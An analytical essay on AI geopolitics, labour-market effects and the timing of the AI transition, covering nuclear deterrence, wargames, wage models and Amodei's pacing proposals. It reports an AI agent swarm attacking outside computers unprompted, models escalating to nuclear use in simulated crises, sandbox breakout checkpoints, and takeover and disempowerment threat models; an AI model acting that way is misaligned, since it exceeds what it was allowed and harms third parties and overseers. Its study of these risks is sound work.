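The example assumed that each state's losses from war would equal a tenth of what was at stake. Attacking stops being worthwhile when those losses reach 15%, and a nuclear war would cause far greater losses. Nuclear weapons also protect a state that has fallen behind. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no country can safely invade it. If China or Russia could count on the same protection whatever happened in AI, its position would not collapse after an American transition, and it would have much less reason to attack beforehand.

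Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state might attack, doubts this. He argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the state would need either an almost perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed practically all of its enemy's weapons.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at nearly the same moment. If there are 100 separate targets and each attack works 99% of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 37% (0.99^100). If each attack works 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. Nobody could rehearse the strike, so a leader would also have to trust a machine's estimate of these odds. The enemy could use decoys to make the strike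 less likely to succeed.

That calculation treats the targets as independent. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might disable many weapons at once, and AI is improving especially fast at cyberattacks. Fearon answers that states already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it further. They could also print random codes on paper, which would not depend on the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily.

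Defence is harder still, because an attacker can send more missiles, change their course in flight, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

Fearon's argument about conquest is persuasive, but his countermeasures are alarming because states that smuggle bombs abroad or let missiles launch without further contact are more exposed to accidents. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a superweapon that doesn't exist could cause an attack, and advises the United States not to oversell what AI can do. That advice is hard to follow when companies need to attract investors. Officials in Beijing can also read warnings like Christiano's that superintelligence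 may be close.

Nuclear weapons also give less protection to places that a nuclear state does not consider vital. Fearon accepts that better targeting, if China had it first, could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan also matters to AI because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would stop most of the supply of chips for new American data centres, without damaging existing ones. The AI race seems more likely to contribute to a war over Taiwan than to an attempt to disarm a nuclear power.

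### Rehearsing a crisis

Researchers study this question through games because they can't run controlled trials of wars. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, people playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped development, though the sample was small. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a more formal series at RAND, in which participants respond to an AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser.

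Other researchers have let language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model run eight fictional countries, which could choose actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. Each of the five models they tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set three newer models against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in.

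These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but weaker evidence about what would happen if leaders only asked them for advice. The models faced no real consequences, and they may have treated the crisis as a story or a game to win. No people played the same games, so we also can't tell whether the models were more reckless than people would have been. And a president who asked a controlled model for a way out of a crisis should get different suggestions from a president who asked how to win it.

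### How far apart the United States and China are

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects the Chinese centre to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, and its total cost to roughly double.

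Chip production is even more unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need, as Huawei does in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. By these figures, Nvidia's total output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The figures compare two companies rather than two countries, and Chinese developers also use chips from other makers.

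Even so, the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, partly because of distillation. While people do most of the research, good engineers and copying can make up for some of China's huge disadvantage in chips. Once machines do the research, a country with more chips can run more machine researchers. China could therefore be in B's position, roughly level today but expecting to fall far behind.

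Little evidence suggests that China's leaders see it this way. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case bombing American data centres would make no sense. American leaders could become the nervous ones later if Chinese chip production keeps catching up.

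RAND has published several strategies for dealing with this uncertainty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared risks, such as misuse, could give rivals a reason to cooperate. The broadest strategy, "Freedom of Action" (September 2026, summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*), recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how the transition will go. The money would pay for safety research, ways to monitor AI at home and abroad, tools for verifying agreements, reform of the security services, and plans for emergencies.

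The options themselves range from developing superintelligence jointly with China to destroying foreign AI projects. RAND's choice among them depends on five questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | buy time and build defences | the case for going faster is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | build and use it | restrain or suppress it |
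| Can states agree on restraint? | cooperate | only coercion can restrain anyone |
| Can one state gain a decisive lead? | the United States might try to keep one | nobody can dictate terms |
| Can a state suppress a rival's AI? | deterrence is possible | rivals can press ahead |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complains that the United States is spending everything on the car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts. Most of the preparations RAND recommends would be useful under any of the seven strategies it considers, so its advice is hard to object to as domestic policy.

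Abroad, the strategy of keeping options open runs into the commitment problem. China would be safest if the United States could rule out using a decisive lead against it, but the strategy is meant to rule out as little as possible. A Chinese official who read it would find both joint development and dominance among the options. The tools for verifying agreements are the part most likely to reassure that official, provided the United States uses them to give up some of its freedom of action.

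## What happens to people's income and influence when machines do the work?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence without anybody deciding to take it away. Firms and governments would keep choosing machines over people because the machines were cheaper or better. This could happen even if each machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

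The argument starts with two reasons why economies and states serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and both also depend on people's work. A government that lives off taxes on skilled workers has a reason to build schools whether or not it cares about children. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the influence that comes from being needed for work because we have never seen a society without it.

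### Economies, states and cultures that need people less

About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If machines did the work, the money would go to the machines' owners, and firms would produce what those owners wanted. Everyone else might still live comfortably on dividends or benefits, but they would have less and less say in what the economy made. In the paper's worst case, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

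States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law. A "rentier state", by contrast, gets its income from oil or other natural wealth and can ignore its citizens. A government funded by taxes on machines would be in a similar position. If machines also did its policing, it would have less reason to fear protests, even if nobody was planning a coup.

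The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep a harmful ideology going. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The example is weak evidence, because people did most of the work of spreading the character.

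A state can keep a market in check by regulating it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also pass between these systems in harmful directions. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to win favorable laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Some remedies also shift the problem to the state. If the state taxes machines to pay everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state protects people from manipulative machine-made media, it gains control over what they hear.

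If every machine obeys an owner, influence passes from most people to the owners rather than to the machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect many owners to lose influence too, because a firm that insists on understanding every decision will lose business to one that lets its machines decide without that check. The owner could still switch the machines off, but would go bankrupt. This loss of influence is plausible in a competitive market, but less plausible for a government or a company with no close rival. If the machines are controlled, influence is therefore more likely to end up with a few people than with no people at all.

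### When machines raise wages and when they cap them

Machines make workers more valuable as long as they can't do the workers' own part of the job. A simplified version of the model in Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows what changes when they can. Suppose that production requires two kinds of work, technical and personal, and that

output = √(technical work × personal work)

Machines do the technical work, and 100 workers each do one unit of personal work. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. At first, machines can't do any personal work. During this stage, quadrupling the number of machines doubles both output and wages, and workers always receive half of output.

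Now suppose that machines learn to do personal work too, but need four units of machine work to replace one worker.

| Machine work available | Output if machines can't do personal work | Wage | Output if they can | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |

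Up to 400 units, machines are too scarce to use for personal work. Beyond that point, a unit of machine work is worth 0.25, so four units cost 1. No employer will pay a worker more than 1, so the wage stays the same while output keeps growing.

Workers in the table still end up earning twice their starting wage. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, proves more generally that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy with no computing, provided that nothing else, such as land, is scarce. But wages could meet that condition and still fall below today's level, which already benefits from computers. If better software let a quarter of a unit replace a worker, without improving the machines' technical work, the cap on wages in the example would fall to 0.25, half the starting wage.

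The wage also depends on whether machines become able to do personal work before or after they become plentiful. If they can do it from the start, while they are scarce, the wage rises to 1 and stays there. If they become able to do it only when there are already 1,600 units of machine work, the wage rises to 2 and then drops immediately to 1, even though output jumps from 400 to 500. A takeoff driven by software would look more like the second case, because machines' abilities would improve faster than anyone could build more machines.

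Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar rise and fall in wages. In their simulations, machines learn every task within either five or twenty years, and wages collapse as that point approaches. If enough tasks stay out of reach, wages can rise forever, or collapse and later recover once investment catches up with automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks may be the ones that stay out of reach, because machines need so much computing to move around and handle objects. People could then keep a nonzero share of national income for a long time. Physical workers such as bricklayers would benefit, at least until office workers retrained and competed for their jobs.

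Wages could also fall below the cost of staying alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses about a one in three chance of this within 20 years, because machine workers would multiply while land and energy did not. Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where they are least bad relative to the machines. Barnett agrees, but points out that this guarantees only that some work is worth doing, and the pay might not buy enough food. His estimate is about wages rather than welfare, since people could live on other income.

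### What American jobs data show

The overall figures for the United States do not show mass displacement. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The labour force shrank by about a million people over the year and the number of unemployed fell by about 900,000, so the number in work barely changed. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an economist who attributes the slow job growth to an ageing workforce and immigration. Some of the people who left the labour force may have given up looking for work after losing out to AI, but these figures don't measure how many.

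Layoff counts are not a much better measure of AI's effect on jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one in every 800 American workers. The count leaves out companies that quietly stopped hiring, and it may include layoffs made to pay for AI rather than because AI could do the work. Another firm's count of such layoffs fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable during those months, so the count must depend heavily on what companies choose to announce.

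Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. The difference between the two numbers, 111,000, shouldn't be read as a net gain in jobs from AI, because the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, the work ends when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer who loses a job can't easily become an electrician.

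The best evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

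We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. In the US Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell 12% over ten quarters, again mostly because of weaker hiring. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

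Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the best reason for doubt. They compared young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries, and found a relative decline of about 16% by the end of 2025. The same comparison showed declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, when no language model could have been responsible. However, the recent decline happened without a recession, which is unusual. Their results from a household survey were much less stable, with a decline of 12% or 2% depending on how they averaged the data.

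Other studies find no harm. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early careers specific to workplaces that adopted AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* reports that local industries more exposed to AI grew in both output and employment. This is compatible with the results for young workers, because an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that hiring has slowed generally, which hurts young people in every industry.

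AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young Americans to get into certain occupations. This effect is far smaller than the displacement the argument depends on, in which most income stops going to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but people's work would still be in great demand.

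In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, from modest to extreme, almost all of the change comes after 2027. Seeing little change in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the argument either, and we can't tell from current data which scenario we are in.

### Could people vote themselves a share?

Even if wages stagnate, a rich society can share its wealth. In the last row of the table, machines earn 2,500 of the 2,600 units of output, so a 4% tax on their income would be enough to double every worker's income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize wants to automate work, expect most people to become vastly better off as wages collapse, since wages are only one source of income. Millions of people already own shares through their pensions.

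This is a better answer to the worry about income than to the worry about influence, because somebody has to keep collecting the tax and paying it out after the recipients have stopped being useful. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, warns that governments might lose the incentive to do this, as it says oil states have. It exaggerates when it includes Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia better illustrates the problem of having income without influence, because many Saudis live well on oil money but can't vote their rulers out.

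Oil did not have this effect in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. So voting can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while the state still depends on their children and grandchildren. Every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens, and oil states that were never democratic are a poor guide to what would happen in a democracy that didn't.

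Owning property doesn't guarantee lasting power, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, and most people would be content with that outcome, but the aristocrats had property to begin with.

Obedient machines might also defend the people they serve. Everyone could have a machine delegate that read every bill, spotted every bad contract and argued as well as the best lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates, among other measures. But a delegate can negotiate well only if its client has something to offer or withhold, so it could not win a pay rise for someone whose employer wanted them to leave. Rich people could also afford more delegates. Delegates would be most useful for organising, because they could help millions of people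 notice early that they were losing income and influence and agree on what to do about it.

The history of automation supports optimism. Over two centuries, automation has raised wages, and people did not lose the vote when they adopted looms, tractors and calculators. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move on to harder ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to decide which sums to do. If machines also make those decisions, and learn new jobs as fast as people invent them, people will have no obvious work to move to. This argument is persuasive for the end of the transition but much less so for 2026, and if AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, people will have decades to adapt.

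### Bargaining while work is still needed

Before the transition, people can bargain because nothing works without them. Afterwards, they would have to rely on whatever arrangements they had already made. The example shows how quickly this could happen. With 1,600 units of machine work and no machines that can do personal work, a general strike would stop all output. Once machines could do personal work, the same strike would cut output by 20%, or by 4% with 10,000 units of machine work.

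People have the least reason to bargain when they are in the best position to do it. Just before the machines learn personal work, wages in the example are four times their starting level, so a strike over the distant future would probably get little support. Workers would also be affected at different times. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while everyone else's are 34% higher. The electricians who build data centres could delay the whole process, but they are benefiting from it. Junior programmers have more reason to object, but fewer companies would struggle without them.

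Nothing would hold owners and governments to a bargain with workers once they no longer needed them, which is the same commitment problem that Fearon described between states. People would therefore do better to ask for things that are hard to take back. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. A share people own is probably safer than a benefit a parliament can cut in its next budget, though a government that no longer needed anybody could seize shares too.

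Societies could also reserve some jobs for people even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. Keeping human judges and police officers would also mean that the state still needed people's cooperation to enforce its orders. But a country that reserved many jobs would give up a growing share of its potential output. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries that protected their people least would then have the most powerful economies, so they doubt that such rules could last without international agreement.

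## Would a slower transition be safer?

A slower transition would give more time to volunteers who have thousands of software flaws to repair and to governments that take seven years to apply a law. But it would also prolong the dangers the world already faces and postpone whatever superhuman machines could do about them.

### Step risk and state risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted dangers by how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. While several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, for instance, every year brings some chance of a nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and it is over once the change is complete. Going faster does not reliably reduce it, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve the danger. (The philosopher Toby Ord's term for step risk is "transition risk", as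 *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.)

If superhuman machines would make the world safer, state risk is a reason to hurry towards them, while step risk is a reason to prepare first. Nobody knows the true size of either, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Making the transition today carries a 10% risk, and every five years of preparation cut that in half. Then

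total risk = 1 − (chance of surviving the wait × chance of surviving the step)

The chance of surviving a ten-year wait is 0.998^10, or about 98%, and by then the step risk has fallen to 2.5%. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.975, or about 4.4%. The table also gives the total risk for slower preparation and for no preparation.

| Years waited | Total risk if preparation halves the step risk every 5 years | Every 20 years | Never |
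|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 8.7% | 13.5% |

With fast preparation, the first year of waiting removes about 1.3 percentage points of step risk and adds 0.2 points of other risk. By about the fourteenth year, another year of waiting adds as much risk as it removes. With slow preparation, waiting reduces total risk only slightly, and if nobody prepares, each year of waiting only adds risk.

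In 2026, people had a mixed record of using extra time well. European lawmakers gave themselves more time by postponing the AI Act's main duties. Open-source maintainers fell far behind on fixing the flaws that Mythos found, while Mozilla repaired its own software quickly. Some preparations, such as replacing old encryption or installing air filters, take years regardless, so a delay is bound to help with those once somebody has started.

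The yearly risk may not stay at 0.2% either. If people stop halfway through the transition, with machines that can already help terrorists or frighten a rival state, each year of waiting might carry a risk of 1%. In that case, even with fast preparation, the best wait in the example is only three years, and it lowers the total risk from 10% to 9.4%.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology in general would probably lower the chance of a catastrophe ever happening, even if it raised short-term risk.

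Part of their argument is that if a certain level of technology is dangerous, faster growth means spending less time there. Suppose the dangerous range takes 40 years to cross at the usual speed, with a risk of 0.5% a year. How doubling the speed would change the total risk depends on whether the speed itself is dangerous.

| Case | Years in the dangerous range | Risk per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
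| Usual speed | 40 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Double speed, risk depends only on the technology | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Double speed, risk rises in proportion to speed | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Double speed, risk rises with the square of speed | 20 | 2% | 33% |

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's other reason is that rich societies will pay more for safety. Rich people gain little from extra consumption but still have their lives to lose, so a growing economy should give up a growing share of its potential output to reduce risk. In their model, risk can rise at first as dangerous technologies appear, then fall as people spend more on protection. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution is supposed to get worse as poor countries industrialise and improve once they are rich. Faster growth gets society to the safe part of the curve sooner.

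This assumes that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, that spending on safety works well enough to outweigh the new dangers, and that growth speeds up protective technologies as much as harmful ones. It also assumes that governments choose reasonably sensible policies, though not perfect ones.

These assumptions fit the AI transition poorly. If Congress needs several years to pass a law however fast AI improves, doubling the pace of AI leaves the law twice as far behind. So the dangers of haste probably belong in the bottom row of the table.

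Misuse is closer to the row above it. If twelve new kinds of attack become possible and each goes undefended for a year, the total exposure is twelve years, whether the attacks arrive over three years or twelve. Spreading them out helps only if defenders work faster with fewer problems at once, or if several undefended attacks do more harm together than they would one after another. Both seem likely. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly evidently thought they would work faster with fewer at once.

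The model is more persuasive about growth in general than about AI. Someone could accept all of it and still want faster progress on vaccines and slower progress on frontier AI.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing with a different method in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. They will all die if medicine stays as it is, so he compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

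His simplest calculation is based only on life expectancy. He assumes that people today have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

His later models account for safety research improving over time, people preferring benefits sooner rather than later, and extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. High risks are still often worth accepting in these models, though he does not recommend a 97% risk.

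The worked example shows why. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, people alive today lose nearly 1% per year of waiting, rather than 0.2%, so the best wait is again about three years. That assumption is doubtful because new treatments would still need trials and factories, and pausing work on new models would not stop doctors from using the existing ones.

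In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people will quote it anyway. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one, only as a part of ethics worth working out separately. In the preface to the version posted there, he says he had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal point of view, but left that for later because the text was already so long.

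The answer could be very different from an impersonal perspective, which counts all possible future people equally. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, from this perspective, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. That figure ignores state risk during the delay. If that risk is 0.2% a year, even someone who cared only about future generations would want to wait no more than about fourteen years.

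The life-expectancy calculation is also much better suited to assessing the risk of extinction than the dangers of obedient machines. By that measure, a permanent dictatorship would be a success if the dictator kept everyone alive.

For many of the input values Bostrom tried, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at about human level across nearly all intellectual work, and then pause briefly before using them fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because safety researchers learn much more from a finished machine than from guessing what it will be like. In the worked example, a year of early preparation lowers the step risk from 10% to 8.7%. If work on the finished machine halved the risk every six months, a year of that work would lower it from 10% to 2.5%.

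A late pause would help least against a seizure of power. The machine would already exist, and a few people at one company or in one government would have exclusive access to it, which is what Davidson and his co-authors worry about. Rivals would have good reason to steal or destroy it. The developer would also have to leave an enormously valuable machine idle, and companies have shown little patience so far, as OpenAI's quick release of Astra suggests. Bostrom himself warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

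Spreading safety techniques might not reduce the total risk, because people may respond by using the machines sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity as a whole could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Amodei thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, points out that he had changed his mind by September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents,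 without being asked, had attacked computers belonging to others, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

He wanted companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, but he did not ask for a halt. He proposed three steps, and *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the second and third.

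1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the access an employee would have, including to training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Rules cover every American frontier company, so that none loses business by slowing down. Amodei prefers "checkpoints" tied to ability. For example, a model that can break out of the closed environments used for testing would need certified safety properties before release. Companies may also need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
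3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** Amodei thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible. Testing through a global standards body would be hard to enforce, a speed limit on AI that improves AI is just about possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Bostrom makes a similar argument for pausing late.

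Both of his reasons are mainly about machines that people fail to control. If we assume the machines are controlled, only the speed remains a concern, not the swarm. Amodei says society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI, but he says little about what anyone would do with that time. In the worked example, waiting one year lowers the total risk from 10% to 8.9%, and waiting two years lowers it to 7.9%. But those figures assume somebody is preparing for misuse, coups and unemployment, which alignment researchers are not doing.

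The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly supported the proposal in public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already publicly opposed slowing down, and the Trump administration called the idea a hoax. Voters seem to agree with Amodei. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

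Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf's best point is that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish the banks severely, while METR cannot punish anyone.

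Others want to go much further. Christiano, who fears an AI takeover within a year, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to Mowshowitz. Better security would help even if every machine were obedient, because a thief who steals a controlled model becomes its operator. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, whereas Amodei talks about one or two.

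### How much a waiting period would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. Models that reached certain levels of ability would need matching safeguards before training or use could continue. To limit the pace of progress, a company that had trained a significantly better model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

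The speed limit directly targets the software loop, and it would matter more the faster that loop ran. In the earlier example, training runs last three months, then six weeks, then three weeks and so on, so any number of them fit into six months. With a 60-day wait between runs, the first five would take nearly fourteen months, and later runs, however short, could happen at most about six times a year. With a 14-day wait, the first five would take about seven and a half months.

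These figures exaggerate the effect, because older models could keep doing research during each wait. Lifland's model accounts for this and gives smaller delays. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But Amodei's rule would cover only "significantly" better models, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

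Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the takeoff would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors.

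Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that it will delay dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because research continues in the meantime, so the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November.

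The delay did free people for other work. Anthropic says that it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over a hundred more to follow, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Those measures may do more to reduce the dangers of obedient machines than the delay itself. In the worked example, they make the step risk halve faster.

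### Rivals, stored-up chips and cheating

If a country slows down alone, its lead limits how long it can delay without falling behind. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, which would barely cover the year or two he wants. He proposes to lengthen the lead by tightening export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and by stopping distillation and theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that these measures, together with the existing lead, leave room for reasonable precautions. But a longer American lead would also do the most to make China fear the transition, and Fearon's example shows how a state might act on that fear. Export controls also make an international agreement harder to reach.

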